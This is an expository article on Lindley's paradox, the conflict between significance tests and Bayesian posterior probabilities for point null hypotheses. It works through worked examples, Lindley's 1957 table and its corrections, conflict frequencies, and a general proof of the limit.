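# Lindley's 1957 paradox and the lump of prior probability on a null value

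## Exact hypotheses, p-values and prior probability

Lindley's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, is a conflict between two standard ways of testing whether an unknown quantity equals an exact value. On the same data, a significance test can reject the value at the 5% level while Bayes's theorem gives it a 95% probability. The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1957) derived the conflict from a textbook measurement problem in *A Statistical Paradox*. He also argued that it would arise with almost any prior probabilities that put a lump of probability on the exact value being tested. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had developed the Bayesian test during the 1930s.

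### The significance test

Suppose we take n measurements of an unknown quantity θ. Each comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on θ, with a known standard deviation σ, the typical size of a measurement's error. For example, θ might be the average change in blood pressure that a drug produces, and the hypothesis that the drug has no effect would be θ = 0. A hypothesis that θ equals one exact value, θ0, is called a point null. The alternative, θ ≠ θ0, includes every other value, however close to θ0.

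The sample mean x̄ is the natural estimate of θ. Errors partly cancel in an average, so x̄ scatters around θ less widely than a single measurement does, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. This is the standard error. With 100 measurements it is a tenth of σ, and with 10,000 it is a hundredth. The distance of the sample mean from θ0, in standard errors, is

z = √n(x̄ − θ0)/σ.

If the point null is true, z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the values of n and σ. A z of 2 is therefore as unusual under the null with ten measurements as with ten million.

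The two-sided p-value is the probability, if the point null is true, of a result at least as far from θ0 in either direction as the one observed. It equals p = 2(1 − Φ(|z|)), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. A true null produces a deviation beyond one standard error about once in three trials, beyond two about once in 22, and beyond three about once in 370. These figures are from Fisher (1925), *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the manual that fixed the 5% rule. A true null produces a deviation beyond 1.96 standard errors one time in twenty, and Fisher wrote that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit" for calling a deviation significant, giving no other reason there. According to *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance*, Fisher was restating older conventions that used the "probable error", a unit about two-thirds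 the size of the standard error. Three probable errors are almost exactly two standard errors.

A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the null has a 5% probability of being true. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar warn against this reading and against treating the p-value as a measure of an effect's size or importance. Even a tiny effect will produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) describe a trial of a reading app with 100 pupils in each group and p = 0.034. If the app had no effect, about 3 in 100 such trials would still show a difference at least that large. This does not mean that the app has a 97% probability of working.

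Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, imagine an astronomer who looks back over a long record of tests in which half the point nulls were true. Among the true nulls, 5% gave a z beyond 1.96, but the astronomer wants to know what proportion of the results with z between 1.96 and 2 came from true nulls. Berger and Sellke show that it is at least 22%, whatever the sizes of the real effects in the other half of the tests. The proportion is this high because results in so narrow a band are uncommon when the null is true but not very common when it is false either.

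The p-value still has defenders. An ASA task force, set up after a 2019 editorial recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant", replied that significance tests are important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. Despite the debate, practice has hardly changed. Patra and Jha cite a text-mining study which found that, since 1998, between 94% and 98% of papers reporting p-values have contained at least one at or below 0.05.

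### Bayes's theorem and the Bayes factor

The probability that the null hypothesis is true depends on two things the p-value does not include, which are how plausible the null was beforehand and how well the alternative accounts for the data.

The prior is the set of probabilities that the hypotheses have before the data are seen. The likelihood of a value θ is the probability of the observed data if θ is the true value (for continuous measurements, the probability density). In the running example, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(x̄ − θ)²/2σ²), a bell-shaped curve in θ that peaks at the sample mean. Its height at θ0 is exp(−z²/2) times its peak height. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data are seen.

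With two hypotheses the theorem is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability of the null divided by the probability of the alternative:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor is how many times better the null predicted the data than the alternative did. For the point null, prediction is straightforward, since a single θ0 fixes how probable every possible sample mean is. The alternative θ ≠ θ0 predicts nothing until somebody specifies how probable each of its values would be if it were true. That distribution is the alternative prior, g(θ). Every θ under it gives some density f(x̄ | θ) to the observed mean, and the alternative's predictive success is the average of those densities, weighted by g:

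Bayes factor = f(x̄ | θ0) / ∫ f(x̄ | θ) g(θ) dθ.

Above 1 it favours the null, below 1 the alternative.

A coin-tossing example in Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, shows how much the Bayes factor depends on the alternative hypothesis. A fair coin lands heads five times running with probability 1/32, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031. When the alternative is a two-headed coin, the Bayes factor is 1/32, strong evidence that the coin is not fair. When the alternative is a tosser whose coins land heads about 51.5% of the time, the Bayes factor is 1/1.17, which is almost no evidence, although the tosses and the p-value are the same. If the fifth toss had been tails, the two-headed coin would have been ruled out, but the p-value would have risen only to 0.19.

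### Giving one value a probability of its own

None of this works on a point null with zero prior probability. Uncertainty about a continuous quantity is usually described by a probability density, which gives every exact value zero probability. The density is a curve over the possible values, and the probability of a range is the area under the curve across that range. If the curve is normal, centred on θ0 with standard deviation σ, the probability that θ lies within 0.01σ of θ0 is about 0.8%, and the probability that it lies within 0.001σ is about 0.08%. The exact value θ0 has no width, so its probability is zero, even though the curve is highest there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simpler example, in which a person spreads belief evenly over a coin's possible biases. The range from a to b then has probability b − a, so "the coin is fair" has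 probability 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. A million tosses split exactly evenly would concentrate the person's belief very close to 0.5, but the probability of exactly 0.5 would still be zero.

The remedy is a mixed prior, which places a lump of probability c on the single value θ0 and spreads the remaining 1 − c over the other values according to the alternative prior. Its graph is a smooth hill of area 1 − c with a thin vertical spike at θ0. The spike has no width, so c is read directly from it rather than measured as an area. Statisticians speak of "probability mass" at the point. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, explains that physicists write the spike as a Dirac delta function, an idealised peak of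 zero width and finite area. Whether any exact value deserves such treatment is disputed.

The idea is older than Lindley's paper. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of giving a general law some prior probability to articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys wrote between 1919 and 1923. They find the explicit mixture of a lump and a density in a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane's example was a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, and a cross then separates them in half the offspring, a rate of exactly 0.5. In the twelfth case they share a chromosome, and the rate can be anything from 0 up to 0.5. So Haldane put a lump of 11/12 on 0.5 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly between 0 and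 0.5. He then imagined 160 separations among 400 seedlings, four standard errors below the 200 expected at a rate of 0.5. These data reduced the probability of a rate of exactly 0.5 from 92% to 2.8%.

Jeffreys built a general method of testing on priors that put a lump of probability on the null value. In a 1983 interview with Lindley, which Etz and Wagenmakers quote, Jeffreys named this kind of test as a main contribution to statistics. The test gives a constant a 50% chance of being exactly zero and spreads the rest over its other possible values.

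### One hundred measurements

In a simple example with n = 100, σ = 1 and θ0 = 0, the standard error is 0.1, so a result exactly at the 5% significance level (z = 1.96) has a sample mean of 0.196. The null has prior probability c = 1/2, and the prior under the alternative is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1.

Under the null, the sample mean follows a normal curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Its density at 0.196 is 0.584. Under the alternative, θ varies with variance 1 and the sample mean varies around θ with variance 0.01. The variances add, so the sample mean follows a normal curve with centre 0 and standard deviation √1.01, or about 1.005. Its density at 0.196 is 0.389. Dividing the first density by the second gives a Bayes factor of 1.5.

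For other sample sizes and other values of z, the same steps with this alternative prior lead to

Bayes factor = √(n + 1) · exp(−(z²/2) · n/(n + 1)),

which here is √101 · exp(−1.902), or 10.05 × 0.149, again 1.5. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the null has gone up from 50% to 60%. Berger and Sellke print the same 60% in their table for this prior. Aust and colleagues offer a shortcut that lands on the same factor, three times the p-value times √n, or 3 × 0.05 × 10. A more sceptical starting point changes the level but not the direction: with c = 20%, the null would rise to about 27%.

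So a result that Fisher's rule counts against the null has made the null more probable. A sample mean of 0.196 is well out in the tail of the null's curve, where the density is only 15% of its peak. The same mean is close to the centre of the alternative's curve, at 98% of the peak, but that peak is only a tenth as high as the null's because the alternative spreads its probability over sample means from roughly −2 to 2. If somebody had named θ = 0.196 in advance as the sole alternative, the data would have favoured it by almost 7 to 1. The actual alternative averages over the whole prior, which includes many values of θ that make the result improbable. Cousins notes that this penalty on an imprecise hypothesis is commonly called the Ockham factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

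Without the lump, the prior is just a smooth curve, and the same hundred measurements raise its height at θ0 from 0.399 to 0.599, again a factor of 1.5. But the probability that θ equals θ0 exactly is still zero. The factor of 1.5 changes the probability of the point null only if the prior has a lump at θ0.

With ten measurements instead of a hundred, and z still at 1.96, the formula gives a Bayes factor of 0.58, and the probability of the null drops from 50% to 37%. The evidence therefore favours the alternative at n = 10 and the null at n = 100, even though the p-value is the same. Patra and Jha's reading app shows a similar reversal. A gain of 0.30 standard deviations with 100 pupils in each group and a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 in each both give p = 0.034. With an alternative prior of standard deviation 0.5, the smaller trial favours an effect by about 2.2 to 1, and the larger one favours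 no effect by about 3.7 to 1. If n increases further while z stays fixed, the probability of the null keeps rising.

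## Lindley's 1957 calculation

Lindley worked out where this rise ends. The measurements, the point null and the lump of probability c on θ0 are the same as before. For the alternative prior, Lindley spread the remaining 1 − c evenly over an interval I that contains θ0, instead of using a bell curve.

### The posterior probability at a fixed z

The lump and the interval both contribute to the total probability of the data, and the posterior probability of the null is the lump's share of that total. Both contributions depend on the likelihood curve, scaled here to a peak height of 1. The curve's height at θ0 is then exp(−z²/2), so the lump contributes c · exp(−z²/2).

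The interval contributes the area under the same curve across I, multiplied by the prior density there. If the sample mean lies well inside I, almost the whole bell falls within the interval, and its area is σ√(2π/n). Suppose that I has length 1, so that the density is simply 1 − c. (Lindley's formula omits the length, which comes to the same thing.) Then

probability of the null = c · exp(−z²/2) / [c · exp(−z²/2) + (1 − c)σ√(2π/n)].

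Lindley next supposed that the sample mean is just significant, whatever the sample size. In a two-sided 5% test it then lies 1.96 standard errors from θ0, at x̄ = θ0 + 1.96σ/√n. With z fixed in this way, n appears in only one place in the formula. Dividing top and bottom by (1 − c)√(2π) collects the constants into a single number,

A = c · exp(−z²/2) / [(1 − c)√(2π)],

and leaves

probability of the null = A / (A + σ/√n).

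For c = 1/2 and z = 1.96, A is 0.0584. The other term, σ/√n, is the standard error, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the fraction tends to 1. A smaller lump or a more extreme result reduces A but doesn't change the limit. At z = 5, A is 0.0000015, and the probability of the null still tends to 1.

In the fixed-z limit, n grows while z stays the same. The limit compares experiments of different sizes with the same p-value. It does not describe a single experiment that keeps collecting data, because z would then stay constant only if the sample mean approached θ0 at exactly the rate at which the standard error shrinks.

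For any significance level α and any prior probability c above zero on the null, there is a sample size at which a result is significant at level α and yet the null has a posterior probability of 1 − α. This strong conflict is what Lindley called the paradox. At the 5% level, the 95% confidence interval (the values of θ that a 5% test would not reject) just excludes θ0, while the posterior probability of θ0 is 95%. In a weak conflict, the result is significant but the Bayes factor for the null is above 1, so the data have raised the null's probability.

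Lindley criticized using a significance level as a measure of conviction. A probability of 1/2 expresses the same strength of belief whatever the hypothesis. Lindley wanted a 5% significance level to be just as consistent, but the formula shows that its meaning depends on n.

### The table and two slips

The last column below comes from Lindley's table, which takes σ = 1 and c = 1/2. The other columns follow from the same formula.

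| Measurements (n) | Distance of sample mean from θ0 | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.18 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.58 | 0.369 |
| 300 | 0.113 | 1.01 | 0.503 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 5.8 | 0.854 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 18.5 | 0.949 |

All five results have a p-value of 0.05. Such a result lowers the probability of the null when there are fewer than about 300 measurements and raises it when there are more. In the earlier example, 100 measurements were enough to raise it to 60%. The threshold is higher here because the alternative has a different prior. Near θ0, the uniform prior of length 1 has height 1, while the normal prior with standard deviation 1 has height 0.4, so a result close to θ0 is more probable under the uniform alternative.

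The first row is inaccurate because the assumption behind the formula fails there. The sample mean is 0.62 from θ0, which is outside an interval of length 1 centred on θ0. Without the approximation, the probability of the null is about 0.34. By n = 100 the error is negligible.

When the significance level is held fixed, the null's posterior probability rises only slowly as the sample grows. Lindley used this to explain why significance tests had served scientists well. In experiments of moderate size, a result at the 5% level is evidence against the null, or at least not evidence for it, so the significance test and the Bayesian calculation rarely conflict.

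The null's probability rises more slowly than Lindley's text suggests. Lindley put the strong conflict at about 10,000 measurements, but the null's probability in the table is only 85% at that point. To reach 95%, the standard error has to fall to one-nineteenth of A, which takes about 105,700 measurements. The same slip affects Lindley's example of a telepathy experiment in which guessing succeeds one time in five. There σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the required numbers are 0.16 times as large. Lindley gave 1,600 trials, but the formula gives about 16,900. Lovric (2019) pointed out both errors in *On the Authentic Notion, Relevance, and Solution of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*. They do not change the limit, but a strong conflict needs more than ten times as much data as Lindley stated.

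Even the corrected figure is less than half the 37,100 guesses that a Mrs Stewart made in the experiment Lindley had in mind. A large sample favours the null only when z is modest, and she scored 9,410 successes where chance predicts 7,420, which gives a z of nearly 26. Lindley put the posterior probability of the chance hypothesis at around 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so the posterior did not conflict with the significance test.

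The strong conflict requires more measurements if the lump is smaller. With c = 10% instead of 50%, it takes about 8.6 million at the 5% level. A stricter significance level also raises the number, both because z is larger and because the null has to reach a higher probability. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, tabulates the minimum sample sizes for c = 1/2. With Lindley's uniform prior, the minimum rises from 105,685 at the 5% level to about 47 million at the 1% level. With a normal alternative prior of standard deviation σ, it is 16,816 at the 5% level. Lovric's figure of 2.2 million for the normal prior at the 1% level is wrong, because it corresponds to z = 2.326, the two-sided cut-off for 2%. The correct cut-off, 2.576, gives about 7.46 million.

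### Why a larger sample favours the null at the same z

When c = 1/2, the two terms in Lindley's formula are the probability densities of the observed z under the null and under the alternative. The first, A, is the height of the standard normal curve at z, which is 0.0584 at z = 1.96 for any n. The second is the standard error, σ/√n. Under the alternative, predictions for z are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, which is √n/σ standard errors long, so the density is σ/√n. With σ = 1 and 100 measurements, the interval is 10 standard errors long and the density is 0.1. The density falls to 0.01 with 10,000 measurements and to 0.0031 with 105,700. At 105,700 measurements, the density at z = 1.96 is 19 times higher under the null than under the alternative.

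Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, explain the same mechanism in terms of the values of θ that the data rule out. At n = 100, about 40% of the values in the interval lie within two standard errors of the sample mean. That share falls to 4% at n = 10,000 and 1.2% at n = 105,700. The result is improbable under the remaining values, but they still count in the average likelihood under the alternative. The result is almost 7 times as likely under the best single value, θ = x̄, as under the null, but that value was not specified in advance. Jeffreys, whom they quote, wrote of such a choice that "we must allow for the fact that it is a selected value". Averaging over the prior makes that allowance automatically, and the allowance grows as the data single out a smaller part of the interval.

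An example by the statistician Jack Good, which Wagenmakers and Ly simplify, needs no averaging. A bag contains ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Getting 120 white balls in 200 draws, 429 in 780, or 9,690 in 19,000 gives a p-value of about 0.006 each time. The nearest rival hypotheses are four and six white balls, and six predicts 60% white. The 200 draws match that prediction exactly and favour six white balls over five by about 56 to 1. The 780 draws were 55% white, halfway between the predictions for five and six, and favour neither. The 19,000 draws were 51% white and favour five over six by a factor of more than 10¹³⁰.

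A defender of significance tests could reply that such a bag calls for a different test, which directly compares the hypothesis of five white balls with that of six. The example also depends on the gap between 50% and 60%. A continuous θ has no such gap, since some alternative value always fits the data at least as well as θ0 does. The small share of prior probability that the alternative gives to values near θ0 takes the place of the gap.

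Lindley described the difference between the two methods geometrically. The p-value is the area under the null's curve at or beyond the observed result, while Bayes's theorem uses the curve's height at that result. Before the experiment, it may make sense to ask how often a result will fall in the tails. Lindley argued that afterwards, when the experimenter knows the result fell exactly at the edge of the tails, the relevant comparison is between the likelihoods at that point.

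Jeffreys had found all this two decades earlier. Wagenmakers and Ly trace it through 16 articles and two books from 1935 to 1957. In the 1935 article, Jeffreys showed that the Bayes factor for comparing two samples contains a term that grows with the sample size, and concluded that no fixed multiple of the standard error can serve as the threshold for significance. By 1936 Jeffreys had the same general form as Lindley's result, a constant times √n · exp(−z²/2). In one real case, based on 12,319 observations of Venus, the planet's orbit appeared to shift by 3.5 standard errors more than Einstein's law of gravitation allowed, with a p-value of about 0.0004, but Jeffreys's test favoured random error by about 6 to 1. Lindley credited Jeffreys in the 1957 paper with noticing the difference between the two approaches but said that Jeffreys did not emphasise it, a judgement that Wagenmakers and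 Ly reject. Lindley later recalled attending Jeffreys's lectures in 1947 without appreciating the point.

### How often the two methods disagree

Jeffreys played down the practical consequences. By 1937, the orbit of Venus was the only case he had met in which the choice of method would change the decision. Two years later, in *Theory of Probability*, he wrote that opposite decisions were possible in large samples, "But they will be very rare." Cousins finds this attitude curious. Lovric argued in 2025 that Jeffreys was wrong, and that the paradox is an everyday occurrence in datasets of millions or billions of observations.

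The frequency is easy to calculate when the alternative prior is normal with standard deviation σ. By the formula in the earlier example, the Bayes factor equals 1 when z² = (1 + 1/n) · ln(n + 1), which gives z = 3.035 for 10,000 measurements. A result between 1.96 and 3.035 standard errors from θ0, in either direction, is therefore a weak conflict.

If the null is true, 5% of experiments give a z beyond 1.96 in either direction and 0.2% give one beyond 3.035, so about 4.8% end in a weak conflict. If the null is false and θ varies as the alternative prior describes, z has a standard deviation of about 100, so only 0.9% of experiments give a z between those limits. When true and false nulls are equally common, about one experiment in 36 produces a conflict. None of these conflicts is strong, because a strong conflict with this prior requires at least 16,816 measurements.

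Conflicts are therefore uncommon as a share of all experiments, much as Jeffreys said. But at this sample size, about 95% of the significant results that come from true nulls are conflicts, so a researcher who tests many true nulls in large samples will find that the Bayes factor conflicts with nearly every false positive.

The break-even point rises slowly, from 2.16 at n = 100 to 3.72 at n = 1,000,000. Jeffreys had noted in 1939 that it depends on √(log n). *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) derives the same rate of growth for the cut-off that minimises the expected loss from wrong decisions. By that standard, any fixed cut-off is too low once n is large enough.

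Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, object that z does not stay fixed as the sample grows. If the null is false by a fixed amount, z grows in proportion to √n and soon exceeds the break-even point, so both methods reject the null. If the null is true, z stays within its usual range while the break-even point rises, so the Bayes factor comes to favour the null. They conclude that the paradox occurs with vanishingly small probability in large samples. This is correct for a fixed real effect but not for a true null. A 5% test rejects 5% of true nulls at every sample size, and in a very large sample the Bayes factor favours the null in almost all of those cases, so the rate of conflict under a true null tends to 5%.

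Ormerod and colleagues include an example of the conflict in real data. In an experiment published in 1987, a subject tried to influence random event generators by thought alone. Out of 104,490,000 trials, 52,263,470 were successes, which is 18,470 more than half. That excess is 3.6 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0003. Ormerod and colleagues apply a standard Bayesian test, in which the alternative prior covers every success rate from 0 to 1, and get a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of pure chance. This is enough to raise the probability of pure chance from 50% to about 95%. The test favours chance because the observed success rate was 50.018%, and an alternative spread over the whole range gives very little probability to rates so close to 50%.

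Conflicts are most common when an effect is real but tiny. In Lovric's 2019 simulation, the null is that the mean height of a population of women is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. When the null was true, 53 of 1,000 simulated samples of 100,000 women gave a weak conflict, as did 46 of 1,000 samples of a million, close to the expected 5%. When Lovric moved the true mean to 170.007 cm, the count rose to 103 in the samples of 100,000 and to 550 in the samples of a million. In those 550 samples, the test result was significant but the Bayes factor favoured the false null.

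Lovric takes this as proof that conflicts are common, but the rate depends on how large the effect is relative to the standard error. A difference of 0.007 cm is 2.3 standard errors in a sample of a million, which is between 1.96 and the break-even point of 3.72. With ten million women, the same difference would be 7.4 standard errors, well above the new break-even point of 4.0, and fewer than one sample in 1,000 would give a conflict. How often the methods disagree therefore depends on how many of the nulls that researchers test are true, or false by only a few standard errors, which cannot be inferred from the size of modern datasets.

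Experimenters can also create conflicts by choosing when to stop. Lindley pointed out that somebody who keeps taking measurements until z reaches 1.96 will eventually get there with probability one, even if the null is true. Reporting the result as significant at the 5% level would then be cheating. The Bayes factor needs no correction, because the likelihood is the same whether the experimenter fixed n in advance or stopped because of the result. If there is a real effect, z tends to reach 1.96 early, when n is small and the result is evidence against the null. If there is no effect, z tends to take much longer to reach 1.96, and by then the same value may be evidence for the null. But z sometimes reaches 1.96 within the first few measurements even when the null is true, and then the result is evidence against the null by both methods.

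## Why almost any prior with a lump gives the same result

Lindley spread the alternative's prior probability evenly over an interval to keep the calculation simple, but argued that the shape hardly matters. The null's posterior probability would still tend to 1 as the sample size grows with z fixed, for "almost any prior probability distribution that had a concentration on the null value". The prior must have no concentrations on other values, and its density over those values must be bounded or, if it rises to infinity at θ0, must not do so "too rapidly". Lindley did not define "too rapidly", and named a method of proof but did not carry it out.

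Statisticians have since repeated the claim in stronger and weaker forms. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, keeps the word "almost". Wagenmakers and Ly extend the claim to any continuous prior, subject to "regularity conditions". Lovric requires only a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, and *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) states the result "regardless of the prior choice". Lovric's version is correct as long as the prior stays the same while n grows. A prior that breaks Lindley's conditions can delay the rise in the null's probability, sometimes enormously, or make it happen sooner, but the limit is still 1.

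### The prior's height at θ0

If the prior density under the alternative is bounded, its shape matters little, as a short approximation shows. The Bayes factor is the density of the sample mean under the null divided by its average density under the alternative. The numerator is √n · exp(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π)).

The bottom is the integral of f(x̄ | θ) g(θ) over θ. Viewed as a function of θ, f(x̄ | θ) is a bell curve with area 1, centred on the sample mean, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The integral is therefore a weighted average of the height of g, in which nearly all the weight falls within a few standard errors of the sample mean. As n grows with z fixed, the bell narrows and its centre moves towards θ0. If g is continuous there, the average tends to g(θ0), which gives

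Bayes factor ≈ √n · exp(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π) · g(θ0)).

This method, which Lindley had in mind, is called steepest descent or, in this simple form, Laplace's approximation. It replaces the slowly changing part of an integral with its value at the peak of the sharply changing part. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses it to reach the same conclusion for any slowly varying prior. In 1955 Jeffreys published a version, which Wagenmakers and Ly quote, that has the prior's density at the null value in the denominator.

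The uniform prior of length 1 has g(θ0) = 1. With σ = 1, 100,000 measurements and z = 1.96, the approximation gives a Bayes factor of 18.5 in favor of the null, the same as the exact calculation. For the normal prior with standard deviation σ, it gives 1.46 at n = 100 and the same z, where the exact value is 1.50.

In a large sample, the alternative prior affects the result only through its height at θ0. Jeffreys preferred a Cauchy distribution to a normal one for the alternative. A Cauchy curve is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, so it allows for very large effects. With scale σ, its height at θ0 is 0.318/σ, compared with 0.399/σ for the normal curve, so the Bayes factor is about 1.25 times as large. Berger and Sellke likewise found that replacing normal priors with Cauchy ones makes a substantial difference only for very extreme results.

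A prior whose density jumps at θ0 needs a small correction, which uses a weighted average of the densities on either side. Haldane's alternative prior for the primroses, for example, has density 2 just below the null value of 0.5 and zero just above it. At z = −1.96, about 97.5% of the weight falls on the side where the density is 2, so the average is 1.95. At z = +1.96, only 2.5% does, so the average is 0.05. An excess of separations therefore favours the null 39 times as strongly as an equally large shortfall, but both Bayes factors still grow in proportion to √n.

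The number of measurements needed for a strong conflict is inversely proportional to the square of the prior odds on the null. For a result at the 5% level under the normal prior, Robert calculates that 164 measurements are enough if the null starts out ten times as probable as the alternative, compared with about 16,800 at even odds. If the null starts at one in a million, the same formula gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

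Lindley also reported a reading of the paradox by the statistician George Barnard that uses only the numerator. With z fixed, the density of the sample mean under the null rises without limit as n grows, because the sample mean scatters over a narrower range. Lindley thought this showed, without any prior probabilities, what was wrong with significance tests. But the density under the best-fitting value, θ = x̄, rises at the same rate and remains almost 7 times as high. Lindley conceded that Barnard's reading leaves out the alternative hypotheses. They are essential to the result because the density under the alternative, an average over a fixed prior, stops rising.

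### Densities that are infinite or zero at θ0

The approximation fails if g(θ0) is infinite. Consider an alternative prior whose density is

g(θ) = |θ − θ0|^(−1/2) / 4

for values within a distance of 1 from θ0, and zero beyond. The curve shoots up to infinity at θ0, but the area under it is 1, so it is a genuine probability distribution. It gives the values closest to θ0 much more probability than a uniform prior does. Half of its probability lies within 0.25 of θ0, and a tenth within 0.01.

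The values of θ that matter are a few standard errors from θ0, at distances proportional to 1/√n. The prior density there is proportional to n^(1/4), so its average under the alternative also grows as n^(1/4) instead of settling at a fixed height. The numerator of the Bayes factor still grows as √n, so the Bayes factor grows as n^(1/4). For σ = 1 and z = 1.96, it is approximately 0.267 · n^(1/4).

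The table compares this prior with three others, for σ = 1, z = 1.96 and even prior odds.

| Alternative prior | Bayes factor grows as | Measurements for a Bayes factor of 1 | Measurements for a 95% probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite at θ0 (the density above) | n^(1/4) | 196 | 25.5 million |
| Uniform, length 1 | n^(1/2) | 293 | 105,685 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | n^(1/2) | 42 | 16,816 |
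| Zero at θ0 (normal density times squared distance) | n^(3/2) | 8 | 71 |

Compared with the uniform prior, the infinite peak barely changes the sample size at which a significant result starts to favour the null, but the strong conflict needs a sample about 240 times as large.

Steeper peaks delay the conflict further. If the density rises as |θ − θ0|^(−k), the Bayes factor grows as n^((1−k)/2). With k = 0.9, multiplying the sample size by a million only doubles the Bayes factor. At k = 1 the area under the curve near θ0 is infinite, so the curve is no longer a probability distribution. Some densities rise faster than every power below 1 and still have a finite area. One example is 1 / (2d(1 − ln d)²), where d is the distance from θ0 and again goes up to 1. The Bayes factor then grows only with the logarithm of n. The limit is the same, but a strong conflict at the 5% level would take more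 than 10¹⁵ measurements, more than any experiment of the kind Lindley described would ever make.

The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme, a density that falls to zero at θ0. Statisticians call such priors nonlocal, and Lovric lists them among the proposals that do not remove the paradox. This one produces the conflict with far fewer measurements. The most probable effects under this prior are about 1.4 in either direction, and effects near zero are very improbable. With 71 measurements, a result that is just significant has a sample mean of 0.23, which is unlikely under the null but about 19 times less likely under the alternative.

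Jeffreys wrote in 1955 that the density at the null value must be above zero, because "otherwise the null hypothesis would always be asserted". The approximate formula does give an infinite Bayes factor when g(θ0) = 0. But if the density is zero only at θ0, the true Bayes factor is finite at every n, and it still falls towards zero if there is a real effect of fixed size.

The same thing happens when a theory predicts a definite effect. Suppose the alternative prior is normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. At z = 1.96, the Bayes factor for the null is about 2 with 100 measurements and about 135,000 with 10,000. The estimated effect in the larger experiment is significant but only 0.02, which is strong evidence against a theory that predicted 0.5.

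### Lumps on other values

The limit also doesn't require Lindley's other condition, that the prior has no concentrations elsewhere. Good's original version of the bag example uses 1,000 balls instead of ten, and the null hypothesis is that 500 are white.

Good compared the hypotheses by their likelihoods. To make the example Bayesian, suppose that every composition from 1 to 999 white balls is equally probable beforehand. This prior consists entirely of lumps, one of 0.1% on the null and one of the same size on each of the 998 alternatives. Suppose also that the number of white balls drawn is always two standard errors above half, which gives a p-value of about 0.046.

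| Draws | White balls drawn | Probability of 500 white | Probability of 501 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 10.6% | 78.7% |
| 4,000,000 | 50.05% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 50.03% | 99.94% | 0.06% |

As with ten balls, the null overtakes the nearest alternative once the observed proportion is closer to the null's prediction than to the alternative's, which here takes four million draws. The null's advantage then grows exponentially with the number of draws, rather than with the square root of that number. If the other 99.9% of the prior were spread evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1, the same ten million draws would raise the null's probability to only about 25%.

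A lump on another value can delay the conflict if that value is close to θ0. A rival value at distance d from θ0 predicts the result better than the null does until n exceeds (2zσ/d)². Here d is 0.001 and σ is 0.5, which gives the four million in the table. For a rival a tenth as far away, the threshold would be 400 million. But each rival lies at a fixed distance from the null, so the null eventually predicts the result better than any of them.

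### A proof for every fixed prior

Good made the central step of the general argument in 1980 with an imaginary student called Simplissimus, who does not see why a p-value of 0.01 should be weaker evidence in a larger sample. In Wagenmakers and Ly's numerical version, the null is that a coin is fair, and the student may choose any specific rival, such as a 57% chance of heads. Good replies by imagining 16,700 tosses with 8,517 heads. The p-value is just under 0.01, but 51% heads is much closer to 50% than to 57%, and the tosses favour the fair coin by a factor of more than 10⁵¹. Whatever rival the student picks, a large enough sample with the same p-value will favour the null over it.

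The alternative in Lindley's problem contains infinitely many rivals, and at any sample size some of them fit better than the null. The proof has to show that these make up a vanishing share of the prior. Let R(θ) be the height of the likelihood curve at θ as a fraction of its peak. With z fixed,

R(θ) = exp(−½(√n(θ − θ0)/σ − z)²).

R(θ0) equals exp(−z²/2) for every n. For any other θ, √n(θ − θ0)/σ tends to plus or minus infinity as n grows, so R(θ) tends to 0. The Bayes factor is exp(−z²/2) divided by the average of R over the alternative prior, so it grows without limit if that average tends to 0.

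To see that it does, choose a small distance r and divide the alternative values into two groups.

- For values within r of θ0, R is never more than 1. They add at most P(r) to the average, where P(r) is the probability that the alternative prior gives to the whole group.
- For values further away, R is at most exp(−½(r√n/σ − |z|)²) once r√n/σ exceeds |z|. This tends to 0 as n grows, so their contribution disappears.

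In the limit, the average is therefore at most P(r). This is true for every r, and P(r) tends to 0 as r shrinks because the alternative has no lump at θ0, so the average must tend to 0. The same result follows directly from the dominated convergence theorem, which covers averages of quantities that tend to 0 everywhere and never exceed a fixed bound.

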